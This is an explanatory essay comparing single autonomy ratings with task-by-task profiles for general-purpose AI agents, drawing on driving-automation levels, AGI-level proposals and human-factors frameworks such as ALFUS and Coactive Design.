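# Task-by-task autonomy profiles and single autonomy ratings for general-purpose AI agents

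## What does it mean for an agent to work unaided?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal someone has set. A language model by itself only reads and generates text, but an agent can also open web pages, run code, edit files and send messages. A general-purpose agent accepts almost any kind of goal. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, are a current example. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists uses ranging from watching apartment listings to building a website.

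General-purpose AI agents finish some jobs that would take a skilled person a day and fail at others that take a person minutes. Developers, buyers and regulators therefore need a way to describe how much an agent can do without help. They can use a headline rating, which is one level or score for the whole agent, or a task-indexed profile, which gives a separate result for each kind of task. Comparing the two requires first settling what they describe. It is usually called "autonomy", but people use that word for at least three different things.

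### The agent and its loop

The meaning of "agent" has also been disputed. The programmer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model then sorted into 13 groups. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent based on a language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, such as a web search. Surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. The goal provides the loop's stopping condition. Willison deliberately left out who sets the goal, because in some systems one model sets goals for another.

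An older, much wider textbook definition counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that this would include a thermostat, and instead treats being an agent as a matter of degree. On this account, a system is more of an agent the more complex its environment and goals are, the less supervision it needs, and the more the language model controls the order of the steps.

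Engineers call the software around a model the harness, or scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. The second usage fits this subject better, since nobody can give a job to a model without a harness. Chen and colleagues also note that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a result reported for a model is always a result for that model in a particular harness.

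### Competence, independence and running time

People use "autonomy" to mean at least three things, and an agent can have a lot of one and little of another. *Competence to work unaided* is the probability that an agent completes a given task correctly with no human help. *Granted independence* is how much its developer or user permits it to do without asking. *Running time* is how long it works before it stops or somebody interrupts it.

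Researchers on robots and other automated machines separated competence from independence before language-model agents existed. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to live without assistance, while self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region, and neither entails the other. NASA's early Mars rovers were able to do more on their own than they were allowed to, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine act freely in situations it cannot handle.

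An agent can be competent at a task without being allowed to do it independently. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a recently bought television is on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Suppose that this agent would get the request right 99 times in 100. Removing the approval step would not change that figure. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its account on this distinction. It uses "autonomy" to mean only the independence an agent is granted, and treats it as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A highly capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

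Suppose the organiser of a volunteer event gives an agent full control of the shift calendar, and it books the same person for two places at once. The agent was fully independent but lacked competence. The organiser can withdraw its permission in a few seconds, whereas making it better at scheduling may take a new model or a new harness. An assessor can also rate independence without watching the agent work. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a method that scores the code used to run an agent, without setting it specific tasks, but such a score can't show whether the agent will schedule the shifts correctly.

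Running time is distinct from both. An agent that checks apartment listings every hour may run for a month, though each check is trivial, while another may need only four minutes for a report that would take an analyst an afternoon. A long run can therefore reflect either ambitious work or slow work. Feng and colleagues note that the usual definition of autonomy in robotics includes operating without a human operator "for a protracted period of time", and Anthropic similarly writes of "multi-hour autonomous coding sessions" in an engineering post on harness design. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The company calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model could do the same work faster.

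In use, an agent's ability, its freedom to act and the length of time it runs affect one another. Users who see an agent succeed tend to give it more freedom, which can let it run for longer. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design. This describes workplace use reasonably well, but it is less useful for finding out why an agent stopped after ten minutes. The agent may have been unable to continue, reached a limit in its permissions or finished the job.

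It can also be hard to decide what counts as help. Suppose one person approves an agent's refund request after a glance, while another first corrects a wrong order number. The first person contributes nothing to the result, so a correct refund is the agent's own work, but in the second case the success is shared. A fair test of unaided competence is therefore whether the result would have been right if everyone had simply said yes. Questions are harder to classify. An agent that asks which of two bank accounts should receive the money may be acting sensibly, because only the user knows. To measure competence without such exchanges, a tester has to specify the account at the start.

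### Tasks, situations and human time

Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state together with a criterion that somebody can check. "Book a return flight to Lisbon under €200, leaving on Friday" meets this definition, while "Sort out my travel" does not yet. An agent succeeds if the end state exists. For a flight booking, Anthropic counts the outcome as whether a reservation is in the database, not whether the agent reports having made one. The same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so competence has to be a probability instead of a yes or no. That probability may be 90% for one task and 50% for another.

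Much valuable work has no such clear criterion. Experts can disagree about whether a market report is comprehensive, so an agent's competence at writing one depends on whose standard applies. Anthropic proposes wording a task so that two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt has passed.

A domain is a family of tasks that call for similar knowledge and tools, such as software engineering, customer service or household administration. The borders between domains are a matter of convention. Booking a flight, for example, could belong to travel, web browsing or office work. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish tests of one specific task, such as flight booking, from tests of a whole domain, such as web browsing. Reporting results by domain requires choosing which differences between tasks to ignore.

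The situation is everything else that affects the chance of success: tools, permissions, context and feedback. In the refund example, the agent may have a browser or only an email account (tools), and it may or may not have access to the user's account at the shop (permissions). It may have the receipt and the price-match rules, or have to find them (context). The shop's website may reject a wrong order number at once, or accept it, so that the claim fails a week later (feedback). Changing any of these can make an easy task impossible, even if the agent and the goal stay the same. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) observes that the same underlying model can have very different characteristics as an agent, depending on its environment and tools.

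Permissions can be confusing because they fall under both the situation and granted independence. Access to the shop account is part of the situation, because the agent can't do the job without it. Permission to submit the claim without asking is part of granted independence. An agent without access will fail however able it is, while one that has access but must ask first may do everything correctly and then wait for approval.

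Tasks also differ in size, which is commonly measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, bases much of its work on this measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the task, generally with the same instructions and resources as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. These professionals start each task with little background, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

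Human time is a property of the task and is separate from the agent's running time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR regards 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

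### One value or many

With these terms the subject can be stated compactly. Competence to work unaided is a function

p(agent, task, situation),

whose value is a probability between 0 and 1. To take invented figures, p might be 0.9 for an agent that claims a refund with the receipt to hand, 0.4 for the same agent and the same claim without the receipt, and 0.3 for the volunteers' rota.

A headline rating replaces this function with one value per agent, R(agent). The simplest rating is a weighted average of p over a chosen set of tasks and situations, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights on the refund with a receipt (0.9) and the rota (0.3), the rating is 0.6. If the weights instead reflect somebody who files nine of these refunds for every rota, the same agent is rated 0.84. Other ratings summarise p differently. A time horizon, for example, expresses success on many tasks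 as a length of human time. An autonomy level may not summarise p at all if its scale describes how much independence the agent is granted.

A profile keeps some of the arguments of P. It might report P(agent, domain) or P(agent, domain, human time), or add a few contrasting situations. It still averages over different tasks, since "household administration" includes both refunds and rotas, and no tester could record p for every possible task. A rating and a profile therefore differ only in how much they average.

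How much the discarded detail matters depends on how p varies across tasks. Two agents could both be rated 0.5. If one succeeds in half of its attempts at every task, a user who can recognise a wrong result may try again. If the other always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the rest, trying again is useless, but a user who knows which tasks it succeeds at can rely on it completely for those.

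The problem hardly arises for a narrow machine. A thermostat has only one task, as does AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, so a single rating of either machine is nearly the same as a profile. The two can still differ because the situation can vary. Bradshaw and colleagues note, for example, that an ordinary home thermostat is not made to work outdoors in Antarctica. But the buyer of a thermostat knows what it is for and can interpret a test result in terms of that purpose.

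Spam filters and image classifiers had a single task that their makers could test directly, but Kapoor and colleagues stress that people expect agents to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as agents "built to handle everything". Whoever rates such a system must choose and weight a sample of tasks for users whose work may be quite different, and each user must then use the results on those tasks to guess how the agent will do on an untested one. If p changes little between tasks that take people a similar amount of time, that guess is fairly safe and one number may be enough. A single number is also easy to compare across agents and follow over the years. If p varies widely between such tasks, the same number can be a correct average but a bad guide to almost any particular job. A profile would show users this variation, but it takes more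 work to produce and is harder to use in a rule or a ranking.

The question is how much of p(agent, task, situation) a description of a general-purpose agent needs to keep, and what people gain and lose by reducing it to a single value.

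## What do single autonomy levels measure?

An autonomy level is the usual way to describe an agent with one value. It places the agent on an ordered scale of how much a system does without a person. Engineers have published such scales since the 1970s, and several researchers have recently proposed new ones for AI. Most of the recent scales end at 5, but "Level 3" on one usually isn't comparable with "Level 3" on another because the scales measure different things. Some rank systems by how a person and a machine divide the work, while others rank them by how much freedom a designer has chosen to give the machine, or by how well it performs.

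### Ten ways to share a decision

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1, the person makes every decision and the computer at most carries it out. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options or picks an action, but the person decides whether to take it. At level 5, the computer acts once the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person. It always reports back at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides the person should know at level 9. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job.

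An agent that claims refunds could work at several of these levels. At level 5, it fills in the claim and waits for the user's approval. At level 6, it says it will submit the claim in an hour unless the user objects. At level 8, it submits the claim and tells the user only if asked. The scale ranks how much control the agent has over a decision and, near the top, how much the user can find out about it. It doesn't measure how well the agent works, so even a careless agent could run at level 10. The scale also fits single decisions better than whole agents, since the same agent might submit refund claims at level 6 and make bank transfers at level 5.

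### Driving levels and their conditions

The most familiar scale today is J3016, the one for cars, which the engineering standards body SAE International first issued in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels by who does which part of the driving. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what is on it, but not choosing the destination. The fallback is taking over, or bringing the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or reaches the limit of its intended conditions.

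| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
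| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The manufacturer assigns the level according to the roles it intends, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could confirm it. Poor performance does not automatically change the level. A Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if there is a particular road it can't handle, and a Level 4 feature stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it in trials. SAE International also treats the numbers as names rather than ranks, so on its account Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and there is no Level 2.5. The levels in J3016 describe roles more than competence. At Level 2 the user has to supervise the feature constantly. At Level 3 the user may stop supervising but must respond to requests for help, and at Level 4 the user can fall asleep.

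A level also applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so the car's level depends on which feature is on. One car may offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The driver can also turn all of these off and drive at Level 0.

Even a feature's level doesn't fully describe it. SAE International points out that a system's role is independent of the conditions in which it performs that role, and that the SAE scale combines the two for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore has to include its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, lighting, speeds and places the manufacturer designed it for. SAE calls the level and the domain together a "usage specification".

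Some airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses with barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs much more capable technology. Ranking the two by level without considering the domain would put the less advanced technology first.

The first edition of J3016 described these conditions with the term "driving mode", which SAE International later abandoned because it left out many of them. AVSC, an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, published a list of defined variables that manufacturers could use to describe their operational design domains to public agencies and the public. The best-known single scale of autonomy thus comes with a description of operating conditions, although people often quote the level without it.

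### An operational design domain for any request

For an agent that accepts any request, the corresponding index would have to cover the task as well as the conditions. A driving feature always drives, but an agent may file a refund claim in the morning and debug a website in the afternoon. Its index would need to specify the kind of task and probably its length, along with the agent's tools, permissions, context and feedback. "Level 4" alone would leave all of this out. A usable description would be "Level 4 for refund claims under €200, at shops where the agent has the user's login and receipt", which resembles the specification of a shuttle on a closed track.

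A manufacturer can choose the road types and weather conditions a car is designed for before selling it, but the developer of a general-purpose agent does not know what users will ask for. Grouping requests into domains would help only partly, since the agent might do well at one task and badly at a similar one.

Manufacturers also design each Level 3 or Level 4 driving feature to monitor whether the car is within the feature's domain and to prevent activation outside it. A comparable agent would have to recognise when a request was outside its domain, then decline it or warn the user. Restricting the agent's tools is easier, but this limits what it can attempt without ensuring that it does those tasks well. For example, an agent that needs a spreadsheet for household budgets can also use it to prepare a tax return incorrectly.

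Even Level 5, which has no operational design domain, is defined by comparison with a person. SAE International uses a typically skilled driver, who can manage nearly any ordinary road. A Level 5 car may stop in a white-out snowstorm, since that driver could not continue either. General-purpose agents have no equivalent person for comparison, because hardly anyone can prepare a tax return, debug a payment system and plan a clinical trial. An assessor would have to compare the agent with a different skilled person for each kind of task, and would then need an index of tasks even at the highest level.

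### Three scales for AI systems

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate scales for capability and autonomy. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. On the capability scale, an "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The higher levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least matching the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

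A general system receives the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, and therefore Emerging overall. They did not want people to use this overall rating of competence alone, and recommended that developers document the mixture of levels. They did not specify which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass, so two assessors could apply the scale to the same results and reach different ratings.

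Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale runs from 0 (no AI) through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to 5 (AI as an agent). They say it describes the style of interaction between people and AI, unlike older scales such as Sheridan's, which rank how much control a designer gives up to the computer. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but designers and users still choose among them and may prefer a low level for teaching or safety. Capability can also be uneven, so a system rated Emerging overall but Expert at one kind of work might reasonably receive more autonomy for that work than for others.

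Feng and colleagues rank agents only by the independence they are granted, in five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same across the levels, and only the design of the interaction changes. At Level 1, the user plans the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand. At Level 2, they divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At Level 3, the agent does most of the work but consults the user about its direction. At Level 4, the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval or a password. At Level 5, the agent produces the whole report, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off.

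Measuring an agent's autonomy level makes its independence harder to separate from its competence. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all the main tasks, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate. Suppose the required rate is 80%, and an agent succeeds 70% of the time alone, 75% with approvals and 85% when it can consult a user. It would count as Level 3. On an easier set of tasks, the same agent might reach 80% alone and count as Level 5. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its competence and on the tasks. This is useful to know, but it differs from the role the agent's design gives the user, and the same five labels would now stand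 for both.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE scale to AI systems in general, defining autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. At A.0, a system depends entirely on its principal, the person or people it works for. At A.1, it can do a single automated task. At A.2, it can do several, but the principal must be ready to take control. An A.3 system performs most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions. An A.4 system can perform all tasks independently "in certain circumstances", and an A.5 system needs no oversight anywhere.

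On the A-scale, the range of tasks a system can do therefore rises together with its freedom from oversight. The two need not rise together in real systems, and an agent that could do every task but had to ask before each action would fit none of the levels well. A single rating can also cover very different systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model equipped with tools, at A.3. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but needs people to start and end games and deal with technical problems, while Claude can carry out long sequences of actions across many domains. Autonomy is only one of the four dimensions Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use, and the others do distinguish the two systems.

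The phrase "in certain circumstances" at A.4 resembles the operational design domain, but the definition doesn't specify the circumstances. Waymo's self-driving cars are rated A.4, and a reader can roughly guess which circumstances matter for a car, such as the roads and the weather, but for a general-purpose agent they could include almost anything.

### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a bug report. The agent reads the code, finds the bug, writes a fix and runs the tests without asking anyone. A developer must then approve the change before it reaches customers.

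On the autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues, this agent can count as Level 2, "AI as a Consultant", because it plays a substantive role but only when a person invokes it. Morris and colleagues list programming with a code-generating model as an example of that level. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent is at Level 4 because the developer's only role is to approve a consequential action. Feng and colleagues put Devin, Cognition's coding agent, at Level 4 and GitHub's Copilot agent at Level 3. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions, the agent is at A.3 because it does most of the work independently and relies on a person for the critical decision.

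So the same agent, doing the same job under the same rules, is at Level 2, Level 4 and A.3. The ratings differ because Morris and colleagues' definition depends on who starts the work, Feng and colleagues' on what the user does while it proceeds, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's on how much of it the agent handles. The terms are also confusing, because "consultant" refers to the AI at Morris and colleagues' Level 2 and to the user at Feng and colleagues' Level 3. An assessor could also argue that the agent belongs at Morris and colleagues' Level 4, because it leads the work once it has begun. Their short definitions do not specify whether starting the work or leading it matters more.

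The scales can also respond differently to the same change. If the company removed the approval step and left the developer only an off switch, the agent would rise to Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It could stay at Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale, since it would still wait for a bug report. If the company instead kept the approval step and installed a better model that raised the share of correct repairs from 60% to 90%, none of the three ratings would have to change, although the developer who checks the repairs would notice the difference immediately.

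### The case for a single level

Despite these differences, a headline level could be useful because people who build, buy, insure and regulate agents need a common language and currently lack one. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that even OpenAI and Anthropic define agents differently. OpenAI emphasises independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises a model's control over its own processes and tools. Lassiter and Bent also cite research in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. If the levels were well known, those users could learn what to do from one word.

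Driving automation is the best precedent for single autonomy ratings. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, J3016 first helped the field by establishing common terminology. The word "autonomous" had not provided a shared meaning, and SAE International avoids it partly because some people use it only for Level 5 while others apply it to every level.

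Levels also make rules easier to write and enforce. Legislators need a threshold that companies can recognise, and some American states have defined an autonomous vehicle as roughly one at or above Level 3. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, as the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported. A profile with 40 results would require a regulator to set 40 thresholds or decide how to combine the results. Companies could dispute each threshold, and they might advertise their best results and leave the worst in an appendix.

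*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) shows how this could work inside a company. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes six levels based on permission. At Level 1 a person approves every action, and at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan. A Level 3 agent acts freely within set boundaries, such as a $1,000 limit on expenses, and people only monitor a Level 4 agent for anomalies. Higher levels require more senior approval. A business owner might authorise a Level 1 agent, but an executive would need to accept the risk of a Level 4 agent in writing. Reviews might also become more frequent at higher levels, going from once a year to once a week.

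Companies can enforce autonomy levels in software as well as in policy. At Level 1, an approval gate blocks each action until a person agrees to it. A manager can know that the gate is there without understanding the agent's performance on dozens of tests.

A single autonomy rating is also quick to read. A driver who wants to look at a phone needs to know whether the car requires supervision, and will not read a table of test results to find out. Executives approving a purchase and insurers with hundreds of applications are in a similar position. A crude rating may prevent more mistakes than a detailed profile if these people would ignore the profile.

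Finally, a fixed scale lets people follow progress and prepare for it. Morris and colleagues want levels on the path to AGI, instead of a single endpoint, so that policymakers can identify the risks that arise at each stage. A government could decide what to require of an Expert system before anyone builds one. This would be harder with a profile whose tasks changed every year.

These arguments support different kinds of levels. The arguments about common language and enforceable rules best support levels of granted independence, because a developer can set that for a whole agent. For example, an agent can be set to ask before every payment, whatever the payment is for. Tracking progress requires a measure of competence, and a scale of roles measures competence poorly. An airport shuttle from decades ago and a modern robotaxi both count as Level 4, although the technology has improved enormously.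 Quick decisions require information about both independence and competence. An executive can learn from a level that an agent will act without asking, but may wrongly infer that it is competent enough to do so.

Reavis asks whether a system should have a single level of granted independence, since Level 3 might suit some of its actions and Level 1 others. He suggests a matrix that sets controls by autonomy level and type of capability, with stricter limits for financial transactions than for easily reversible actions. He also worries that varying the level this way could make the framework unwieldy.

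## Why tie autonomy to a task and a situation?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long disagreed about whether a system should have a single level of autonomy. Many argue that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation, rather than a property of the machine alone. On this view, asking how autonomous a drone is without saying what it is doing and where is like asking how far away Paris is without giving a starting point.

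### The case against a single scale

The first "myth" that Bradshaw and colleagues list is that autonomy has one dimension. A machine can be low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness, so it has no proper place in a single ordering. It can also be unclear which of two systems ranks higher. One agent might answer routine emails without asking anybody, while another plans a whole conference but asks before each booking. The email agent needs less approval, but the conference agent does harder work, and the meaning of "autonomy" doesn't determine which should count for more.

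Bradshaw and colleagues also reject levels as a scientific basis for planning the development of machines. They argue that levels treat gathering information, reasoning, acting and coordinating with others as interchangeable, although these make different demands. Levels also encourage people to picture a job as a series of steps, each handed to either the person or the machine, when much of the work happens at once and members of good teams check and support one another. Bradshaw and colleagues add that engineers can't work out from a level what software to write. This is a serious fault in a planning tool but not in a label for buyers, which doesn't have to guide engineers.

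For general-purpose agents, the most important part of Bradshaw and colleagues' argument is that "autonomous system" is a misnomer, because no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous, for example, but relies on a team for work that one person can't do, and the team relies on the rest of the Navy. Software may work very well without supervision in the circumstances its designers planned for but fail badly when the context changes. In terms of the function p(agent, task, situation), their claim is that competence can't be written as a function of the agent alone.

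Automation also changes the work that remains for people. A household robot may do many things on its own, but its owner has to set goals for it, monitor it and correct it. An accountant whose agent prepares the monthly accounts has to find mistakes in figures that the accountant did not produce, which takes different skills from producing them. It is therefore misleading to treat an autonomy level as the share of the old job that the machine has taken over.

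### The Pentagon's advisers

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote partly in response to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The Board's task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had funded, and recommended that the department abandon such levels.

One of the Defense Science Board's reasons was that the armed services had misread Sheridan's work. According to the Board, his levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission, but the services had turned them into roadmaps, with each level a harder milestone than the one before. The other reason was that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and people and computers can divide the work differently for each one.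 A drone might hold its course automatically while a person studies the camera images and decides what to look at next. The drone is then at two levels at once, and the division of work may change when it lands.

The Board believed that this mistake caused practical problems. Developers who aimed for a level added functions to the computer instead of looking for the best combination of human and machine abilities. The resulting systems had gaps that extra staff had to fill, and they coped poorly with conditions that nobody had foreseen. The Board still wanted the department to make more use of proven automated features, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base when communications fail. It thought that talk of levels made commanders more afraid of uncontrolled machines.

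Instead of levels, the Board proposed that designers examine three aspects of a system. They would identify whom each function serves, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a mission, and how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of the mission. They would also make trade-offs explicit, such as the one between optimal results in familiar situations and resilience in unfamiliar ones. The same trade-off could arise for an office agent if its developer tuned it to fill in one shop's refund form very quickly and the shop then redesigned the form.

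The Board's advice has some weight because its members had studied how the services bought and used unmanned systems. But in arguing against levels, the Board does not compare programmes that used them with programmes that did not. It also blames rushed wartime deployment for some of the extra staffing, so it is hard to tell how much harm the levels did. The Board and Bradshaw and colleagues are not independent sources, because both draw on earlier research by David Woods, who co-wrote the "myths" article.

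### Four ratings instead of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed one of the earliest alternatives to levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divide a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

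A purchasing agent might collect and rank prices from 30 suppliers without help, but leave the buyer to choose from the best three. It would then place the order by itself. This agent would rate high for acquiring information, analysis and action, but low for choice. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels mostly describe choice and action, so a rating on that scale would not reflect the agent's large influence on which suppliers the buyer sees.

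To use the model, a designer first picks a provisional level of automation for each stage. The designer then considers how those levels would affect people's workload, their grasp of what is happening, their tendency to trust the machine too much and their ability to keep up their skills. Next, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and adjusts the levels. A high level of automation for choices is easier to justify when mistakes have minor consequences.

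The four stages of acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out fit a radar display or an autopilot better than they fit an agent based on a language model. Such an agent may repeat the stages hundreds of times in one job, and the stages overlap, because acquiring information involves choosing what to search for. The stages also don't account for the subject of the work. A purchasing agent could have identical ratings for comparing printers and comparing insurance policies, yet be good at the first and poor at the second.

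### Scoring the mission and its surroundings

In 2003, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began developing *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (ALFUS), a framework that ties levels of autonomy to a context. It describes an unmanned vehicle by the missions it can perform, the environments it can perform them in, and how independently of people it can do so.

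An assessor breaks a mission down into subtasks and scores each on three axes. *Mission complexity* includes the number of subtasks, how they depend on one another and how much coordination they require. *Environmental complexity* covers terrain, obstacles, weather and communications. *Human independence* depends on factors such as how often a person has to step in, for how long, and how much work this involves. The assessor then takes weighted averages of the scores to get a result for the mission on each axis.

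The axes affect one another. A robot that needs no help on a paved road may need constant help in a forest, so an assessor can rate its human independence only for a specified mission and environment. A full description of the robot would be a profile of its results across many missions. For an office agent, environmental complexity might include how often websites change, whether the agent has the right logins and whether error messages are clear.

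ALFUS also has a summary scale that gives a single number from 0 to 10, which brings back the original problem. In an invented example, one robot patrols an empty warehouse and scores 3 for mission complexity, 2 for environmental complexity and 10 for human independence. Another searches collapsed buildings and scores 7, 6 and 2. With equal weights, both average 5. Only the three separate scores show that the first robot does an easy job alone and the second does a hard job with a lot of help.

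### Who can do it, and who can help?

The four stages and ALFUS both describe how much a machine does, whereas Coactive Design starts from how the machine and people depend on each other. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) made this interdependence central to design because they wanted robots to function less like tools and more like teammates. Matthew Johnson's group developed the idea into a working method in *Coactive Design* (2014).

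A designer starts with a table of subtasks and the abilities each requires. For each subtask, the designer judges whether each team member can do it all, do it with imperfect reliability, contribute only with assistance, or do none of it. The designer then considers how the other members could help that member, by making the work faster or more reliable or by supplying something essential.

The shortened table below covers an AI agent that helps an office manager process a team's travel expenses. Its entries are invented for illustration.

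| Subtask | If the agent does it | How the manager can help | If the manager does it | How the agent can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find all the receipts | Not fully reliable | More reliable: photographs paper receipts | Not fully reliable | Faster: searches the team's email |
| Add up the amounts and convert currencies | Can do it all | No help needed | Not fully reliable | More reliable: checks the sums |
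| Decide whether a dinner was for business | Needs assistance | Essential: knows who was there and why | Can do it all | Faster: finds the rule and the calendar entry |
| Authorise payment | Not permitted | Not applicable | Can do it all | More reliable: points out duplicate claims |

The rows lead to different arrangements. The agent should do the arithmetic, and the manager should authorise the payment with the agent checking for duplicates. For the dinner, either could take the lead, but the agent can't finish without the manager. A single level, such as "the agent acts and the manager approves", wouldn't show that the manager has to supply information halfway through. It also wouldn't show that paper receipts are missing, which the manager can't spot from the total alone.

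"Not permitted" is an addition to the original categories, which concern ability and leave out granted independence.

Designers can use the finished table to work out what the agent's interface needs. According to Johnson's group, each member of the team must be able to see what the others are doing, predict what they will do next and direct them. The expenses agent should therefore show which receipts it has found, explain beforehand what it does with an unreadable one and let the manager reclassify a dinner without starting again.

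Johnson and colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest with simulated disaster-response robots, and their team came first out of 26. This shows that the method can work in a demanding project, but the team also had strong roboticists, so it's unclear how much the table contributed to the win.

### Are levels still worth having?

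In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to this dispute. David Kaber, an engineer who had worked on levels of automation for years, wrote the lead paper, and other specialists commented on it. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Kaber acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.

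Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep levels and improve them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) explained that designers need more detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level. Using SAE's driving levels as an example, he proposed adding the predicted effects on the driver's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

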